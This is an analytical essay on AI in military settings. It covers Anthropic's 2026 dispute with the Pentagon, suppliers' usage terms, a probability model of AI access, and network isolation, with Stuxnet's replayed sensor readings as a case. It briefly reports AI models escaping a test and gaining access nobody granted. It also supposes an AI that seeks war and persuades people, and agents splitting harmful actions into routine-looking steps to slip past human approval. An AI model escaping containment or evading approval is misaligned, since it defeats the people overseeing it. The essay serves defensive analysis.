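Once a model is running on a closed military network, the armed forces, rather than the developer, control its connections. Critics who say that no sensible developer would grant dangerous access assume that the developer has that choice. A developer can still try to limit the model's use by contract, and Anthropic's attempt to do so led to the best-documented dispute on the subject.

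### Anthropic and the Pentagon

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic allowed Claude Gov to analyse foreign intelligence and take part in offensive cyber operations. The later dispute concerned two military uses that Anthropic's terms barred, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

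In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days.

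Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

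Amodei refused on 26 February, and the next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The war with Iran began a day later, and Central Command used Claude to help choose targets. Central Command could still use it because the government had allowed up to six months for the phase-out.

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. She ruled for the company again on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally punished it for its criticism. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the label applied under the other law, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according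 to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

The two courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both can be true, because a model keeps its trained refusals on a closed network, but Anthropic has to rely on the customer's honesty for compliance with its contract there.

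Meanwhile, the Pentagon replaced Claude. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had switched months earlier. A month later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir supplies Maven, so it has an interest in describing the change as smooth.

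Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, Lin's ruling alone will not bring Claude back into use, because that ruling concerns the other label.

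In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration is not entirely united. Lin's August ruling mentions continuing government talks with Anthropic about using its newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

### Whether a supplier should have a say

The government argues that voters elect a president to decide how the country fights, and that Anthropic has no such mandate. The appeals court's majority agreed, writing that the president and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. In the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. If an air-defence crew's software refused a request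 halfway through an attack, the crew might have only seconds to find another way to get the answer.

The case for the supplier is that it knows its product's failures better than the customer does. An engine maker can refuse to approve flights above the altitude to which it tested an engine without claiming authority over military operations. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, one appeals judge called the model unpredictable and another called it a "black box". The judges saw this as a reason to let the government exclude Claude, but it also gives the supplier's argument some support, because unpredictability is a reason not to let a model choose whom to kill.

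The two sides in the lawsuits agree that a company may decline to sell and that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. They disagree about whether a supplier can attach conditions to a model that military systems already rely on, and about how far the government may go in response. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's response "a spectacular overreach".

Anthropic's refusal kept Claude off GenAI.mil and eventually out of Maven, but the Pentagon had substitutes within months. One company's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard against escalation unless its competitors refuse the same things.

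### What other suppliers allow

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work within a day of Trump's order and published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but only through the cloud, so the models run in data centres and not on devices such as drones. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safety filters running and involve staff with security clearances.

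| Supplier | Where the model may run | Main barred uses | How the supplier can enforce this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the ban | Partner companies' platforms | Mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare | By contract only |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Cloud only | Mass domestic surveillance, and directing autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | By contract, safety filters and cleared staff |
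| Meta, for its downloadable Llama models | Anywhere | Military use, with an exception for the US government and some allies | By licence only |

OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. The cloud restriction is more concrete, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a distant data centre. But the restriction would not stop a cloud model from sending orders to a weapon over a working link.

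NSPM-11 may also conflict with OpenAI's safety filters, since a company that can block requests can in some sense prevent the use of a system. A supplier that insists on such controls risks losing government contracts. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes that agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

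Less is public about Google's and xAI's contracts. Hegseth's 180-day period ended in early July, before Grok joined GenAI.mil, so both companies have probably accepted the "any lawful use" clause. Google had already removed one obstacle in February 2025, when it dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

### After the summer incidents

Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by early August 2026, the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test. Technology companies offered ideas that would allow federal contracts to continue, and lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Because the measures are secret, the public cannot tell whether they limit what a model may do on a military network.

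Most of the visible changes widened access. The Pentagon gave its staff ChatGPT less than four weeks later, although it had spent months testing the product's security (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). In September, Michael dismissed a widely shared warning about AI from an Anthropic researcher. The clearest sign of greater caution is the Army's request for stricter controls on the cyber-defence agents in Project Griffin.

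### What is known about China

China publishes much less than the United States about its military AI, so most of the evidence comes from purchasing records, research papers and arms makers' publicity. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of CSET analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Such notices show that the military is buying AI widely, but they don't show what permissions it gives the software.

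Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, including members of the Academy of Military Science, had turned an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's licence forbade this, but Meta could not prevent it because anyone can download the model. The researchers presented ChatBIT as a source of information and advice, which would need read access at most. Nothing in the Reuters report showed that Chinese units were using it.

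In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said could drive itself on support missions using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the claim is accurate, the software can control a vehicle, but not necessarily a weapon. The presentation also doesn't prove that soldiers use the vehicle.

The strongest evidence of write access comes from hacking. In the 2025 campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, the hackers let Claude Code act directly on other organisations' computers. NSPM-11 more broadly accuses America's competitors of using military AI and autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, but it offers no evidence.

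### Write access to weapons

Some military software, such as the Patriot missile system's, has had write access to weapons for decades, and newer systems based on machine learning can control aircraft. In 2023 an AI system flew an American X-62A test jet in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board and no live weapons. Each of these systems does one job, and engineers can test it on that job many times before anyone relies on it.

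Evidence that a general-purpose model can command a weapon is much harder to find. The nearest public case is a $100 million prize contest that the Pentagon opened in January 2026 for software that turns an operator's plain-language orders into instructions for groups of drones. A language model suits that task well, and it would need write access to the drones even if a person gave every order. If the model misunderstood an order, the drones could do something nobody intended. But the contest and the plans for ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's proposed cyber agent, are evidence only of what the Pentagon wants to buy.

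The public record clearly shows that general-purpose models run on closed American military networks, where they read secret intelligence and help people choose targets. The conclusion that none of them can fire a weapon without a person passing on the order is only tentative. No public document shows one that can, but the January strategy has a classified annex and Trump ordered another in June. Checking any one system would require a list of the commands it can send and the machines that will carry them out, which armed forces have good reasons to keep secret.

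## How far each pathway depends on network access

Denying AI systems network access would block some pathways to escalation almost completely and barely affect others. The table shows the minimum access each pathway needs, whether a human relay could replace that access, and what denying access would prevent if it fully succeeded.

| Pathway | Least access needed | Can a human relay replace it? | What denial would prevent |
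|---|---|---|---|
| False analysis | None | Yes | Errors from data the system gathers itself |
| Escalatory advice | None | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Cyber operations | Write access to a computer with a route to the target | Partly, and slowly | Most operations by AI agents |
| Automated weapons | Permission to fire one weapon | Yes, but only at human speed | Flash wars, if software loses permission to fire |
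| Nuclear effects | None to search for hidden forces, read access to assess an attack | Partly | Launches by software and errors in live warning, but not the search for hidden forces |
| Strikes on a rival's AI | None | No relay needed | Almost nothing |
| An AI that seeks war | None, if people cooperate | Yes | Direct action by the system, but not persuasion |

A person can type data into an isolated computer and pass on the model's false answer, much as an analyst passed on a chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship. Isolation would stop the model from picking up forged documents online, but the model could still misread what its user supplies. Advice depends on network access even less, because a user can describe a crisis in a few paragraphs.

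An AI agent cannot break into a computer without sending it commands, so cyber operations need write access. A person could type in commands that an isolated model suggested, or carry its software into a closed network on a memory stick. But relying on people would bring back the slow pace and the shortage of skilled staff that have limited hacking so far.

For automated weapons, permission to fire without human approval matters more than network access. Robot boats on opposing sides can react to each other's shots without exchanging data, so cutting their radio links would not stop a flash war. Requiring a person to fire each weapon would stop it, but would also slow defence.

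Analysts could load satellite images onto an isolated computer and search them for missile launchers, although a mobile launcher might move before they finished. Software that assesses an incoming attack needs live sensor data, so denying it read access would keep its errors out of the warning system. Denying it write access would prevent it from launching missiles by itself.

Disconnecting an AI system from networks would not remove another government's main reasons for attacking it. Disconnection might reassure a government that mainly feared its rival would lose control of the system, but only if that government could verify that the system was disconnected. A disconnected AI system that sought war could still try to get people to act for it.

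### A simple model of access

Let *g* be the chance that someone grants an AI system access, and *u* the chance that it gets access anyway when nobody has granted it, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident. The chance *a* that the system has access is then:

a = g + (1 − g)u

For example, if *g* is 0.4 and *u* is 0.1, *a* is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. If every developer refused access, *g* would be zero but *a* would still be 0.1, because refusal alone cannot reduce *a* below *u*.

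Now let *p1* be the chance that a pathway leads to serious escalation over some period if the system has access, and *p0* the chance if it does not. The overall risk is:

risk = a·p1 + (1 − a)·p0

The numbers in the next table are invented. In both examples, better rules and stronger containment cut *a* from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Pathway | p1 | p0 | Risk when a = 0.5 | Risk when a = 0.1 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
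| Cyber operations | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0105 | 0.0029 | 72% |
| False analysis | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.0182 | 4% |

For cyber operations, the starting risk is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0105. Both pathways are equally dangerous with access, but the same cut in *a* reduces the risk from cyber operations far more because little of that risk remains without access. In general, the reduction in risk equals the fall in *a* multiplied by the difference between *p1* and *p0*.

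In this model, stronger containment is most worthwhile for systems that developers have already decided to keep isolated. If developers never grant access, halving *u* from 0.2 to 0.1 also halves *a*. If they grant access 90 per cent of the time, the same improvement lowers *a* only from 0.92 to 0.91.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a military AI system, so the model can help people compare pathways but cannot forecast a war. The model treats access as all or nothing, whereas a real system may read from one network and write to another. It also describes a single system. If 20 independent systems each had a 10 per cent chance of access, the chance that at least one had it would be about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰).

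Denying access can also change *p0*. Staff might trust an isolated system too much, or let it keep using old data. If current data made false analysis less likely, *p1* could be lower than *p0*. If the two values in the false-analysis example were swapped, cutting *a* from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the risk from 0.019 to 0.0198.

The model treats each pathway separately, although one can make another worse. Officers are more likely to believe a false report of an attack if they have just found an intruder in their network.

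### Separated networks and one-way links

Governments have long experience of isolating operational technology (OT), the computers that run power stations, water plants and other physical equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) gives operators detailed advice on how to do it. Physically separate networks share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or computers. To isolate a vital network, the operator also needs to be able to disconnect it and keep it working.

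The Directorate, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, considers physical isolation the most effective protection and virtual networks, which use settings to divide shared equipment, only minimally effective. An AI agent that obtained an administrator's password might change those settings, but it could not connect a cable between physically separate networks.

A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. An air force could use one to send radar readings to an AI system, which could analyse them but not send commands back to the radar. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners recommend a similar arrangement for industry, in which operators push data out to a separate AI system where appropriate. Even if that AI system were connected to the internet, it would have no route back to the equipment.

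*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the limits of these devices. A diode controls only the direction of data and does not check the content, so it could carry a false radar reading. Some organisations install two diodes in opposite directions to get a two-way link, and rely on software to make the incoming data safe. The NCSC advises against this design because a flaw in that software could let an attacker in.

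Nor does a diode stop an officer from believing a false warning on the AI system's screen.

### What Stuxnet showed

The best-known attack on an isolated system is Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and it is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs how it worked from its code and from photographs and film of the plant.

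The attackers bypassed the plant's outer defences by infecting the computers of contractors who had permission to work there. The contractors unknowingly carried the software inside on laptops and USB sticks. An early version spread only when someone opened an infected file in the engineering software for the plant's controllers. A later version could copy itself between computers on a trusted network.

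Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges in two ways. One routine closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the machines. The other sped up the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes and, about a month later, slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. During the pressure attack, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so operators and automatic alarms kept receiving normal readings.

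Isolation did not stop Stuxnet, and the lack of a connection made the attack harder to call off. In August 2010 Iran blocked communication with the servers the attackers used to monitor and modify their campaign. Stuxnet kept running, and according to Langner it had no way to disable the code already on the plant's controllers. A government that sent an AI agent into a closed network could face the same problem if it wanted to stop the agent during a ceasefire.

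Stuxnet also spread far beyond its target. It infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide, partly because the contractors connected their laptops at other clients' sites too.

Isolation may still offer some protection, despite the attack on Natanz. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and Langner concludes that they must have tested the software on working centrifuges filled with uranium gas. Few organisations could do this. The damage was also limited. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* found the overall effect hard to assess, and Langner estimated that the attack set Iran's programme back by two years.

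An AI agent might need less preparation because it could adapt to a plant that its makers understood less well. But it would need somewhere to run. Stuxnet was small enough to fit on an industrial controller, whereas a capable language model needs far more memory and computing power than a controller has. Inside an isolated plant, the agent would have to find a suitable computer or carry out a plan that someone had prepared outside.

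### What isolation costs

An isolated network is harder to maintain. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that software on such a network may miss security updates and that outside specialists can see less of what is happening inside. Staff have to move files on removable media, which may carry malicious code, and the computers that scan those media may also be out of date. Although isolation makes an attack harder to start, it can make a successful one harder to notice.

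Disconnecting a system from networks slows work down, because operators have to replace automatic data exchanges with manual processes, such as telephoning a neighbouring power company to balance supply. A missile-defence crew may not have time for this, since a radar track that arrives two minutes late could be worthless. Cyber defence also requires speed, and a defensive AI agent can shut out an intruder only if it can change the network's settings.

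Operators can keep some links and cut others. The NCSC describes three strategies: cutting every outside connection, cutting only the affected service, and cutting everything except one-way links enforced by hardware. The last would let outside specialists keep monitoring a plant's data during an attack without being able to send anything in.

Isolating nuclear networks can also make a deliberate attack more tempting, as Schneider argued in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. A government that separates its networks therefore needs spare command posts and several paths between them, so that no single attack can disable its nuclear forces.

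### Disconnecting the targets

Isolating AI systems protects a power grid only if every capable developer and user does it, including hostile governments and people who run downloaded models. The grid's owner could instead disconnect it from the network. Sloan (2026), in *The Galactica option*, proposes this for electricity substations, cars and home refrigerators, many of which he thinks were put online only because it was possible. The name refers to the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which an old warship survives an attack by machines because its computers are not networked.

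Sloan estimates that an air gap improves a system's basic security "by about 1000X", but he gives no source for the figure. He accepts that disconnection is not foolproof and mentions the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, which he wrongly places at Fordo instead of Natanz. His stronger argument is that owners would lose little by cutting many of their connections.

Governments have taken some steps in this direction. In *New guidance to help fortify Australia's critical infrastructure*, the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to be able to run vital systems for three months without the internet or any other outside network. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced a similar initiative on 5 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), the initiative is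 not binding and tells operators to assume that attackers may already be inside their networks. The two agencies published joint advice on isolating systems in July, and *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI among the reasons for it.

These plans are less drastic than Sloan's because operators would stay connected in normal times and disconnect only as a threat grew. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, an imaginary electricity company first cuts off remote workers, then remote access from its own offices, then all links to its business systems. It then cuts less important links to other power companies and finally isolates its vital systems completely. The company should decide in advance what would trigger each step.

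In the model, disconnecting a target lowers *p1*, because an AI agent can then do less with its internet access. If disconnection halved *p1* for cyber operations to 0.01, the risk would fall from 0.0105 to 0.0055, even if *a* stayed at 0.5. The target's owner could disconnect it without the cooperation of any AI company or foreign government.

Disconnecting has practical limits. A grid spread over thousands of kilometres may have to use a telephone company's lines, in which case the guidance recommends strong encryption instead of full isolation. Disconnecting also won't stop code that an attacker has already planted if that code can run by itself. In a standoff, a rival that saw a country's power companies going offline might wonder whether the country was preparing for war, so a government might want to announce disconnection drills in advance.

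Disconnecting infrastructure would do little about false analysis, bad advice or the search for hidden missiles. The useful safeguards for those pathways are ones that work while people keep using AI.

### Confirmation, labels and approval

Independent confirmation helps against false analysis whether or not the AI system is connected to a network. Suppose that each of two sources gives a false warning in 1 per cent of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. But if the second source repeats the first in a fifth of cases, both will be wrong in about one case in 480 (0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.00208).

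Two chatbots that read the same intercepted message are poor checks on each other, because a false message could mislead both. At Natanz, the control-room displays and the automatic alarms relied on the same replayed signals. The staff's hearing did not depend on the infected controllers. Langner notes that without their protective headsets, staff might have heard the later attack on rotor speed, because more than a hundred centrifuges were slowing down and speeding up together.

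Readers can see from labels when they need such a check. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, marks some of its products as having "not been touched by human hands". Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, called it the first American intelligence agency to use such a label routinely, ExecutiveGov reports. The label also shows which steps a machine carried out, such as analysing the image or distributing the result, according to a Breaking Defense report quoted by Station HYPO.

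The NGA's software generates the label automatically, so nobody has to remember to add it. This works when the agency's own system makes the product, but it would not work when an analyst pastes a chatbot's answer into an ordinary report, because the reporting software might not detect where the words came from. Labeling then depends on the analyst's honesty and on clear rules.

Pangea Research explains that the two main American standards for intelligence analysis and sourcing do not tell analysts how to document their use of an AI tool. A newer standard does, but only for intelligence based on public or commercially available information. It might not clearly cover a report that combines public shipping records with secret intercepts. Extending the requirement to all intelligence would cost little compared with building separate networks, although readers may start to ignore disclosures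 of AI use once most reports carry them.

Approval rules deal with actions instead of claims. The NCSC advises that systems for monitoring and analysis should have no direct control over equipment. It also describes firewalls that inspect each message and can distinguish commands that read data from commands that change something. An armed force could use one to let an AI system read a launcher's maintenance records freely while holding every other command until a person approves it. The firewall has to decrypt messages to inspect them, so its owner must protect it especially well.

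An officer who spends 30 seconds approving each command can check 120 an hour, while an agent might issue that many in a few minutes. Owners would therefore have to reserve human approval for commands that could do serious harm, but an agent might still reach a harmful result through a series of steps that each looked routine. Where approval is too slow, as in missile defence, armed forces can use automatic limits that work like circuit breakers.

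People are most likely to bypass approval in an emergency. The NCSC accepts that operators sometimes need a way around normal controls for safety reasons, and advises that any attempt to use it should trigger the highest level of alarm. In an armed force, the same rule would alert senior officers at once if someone allowed an AI system to act without the usual approval, while they might still have time to stop the system.
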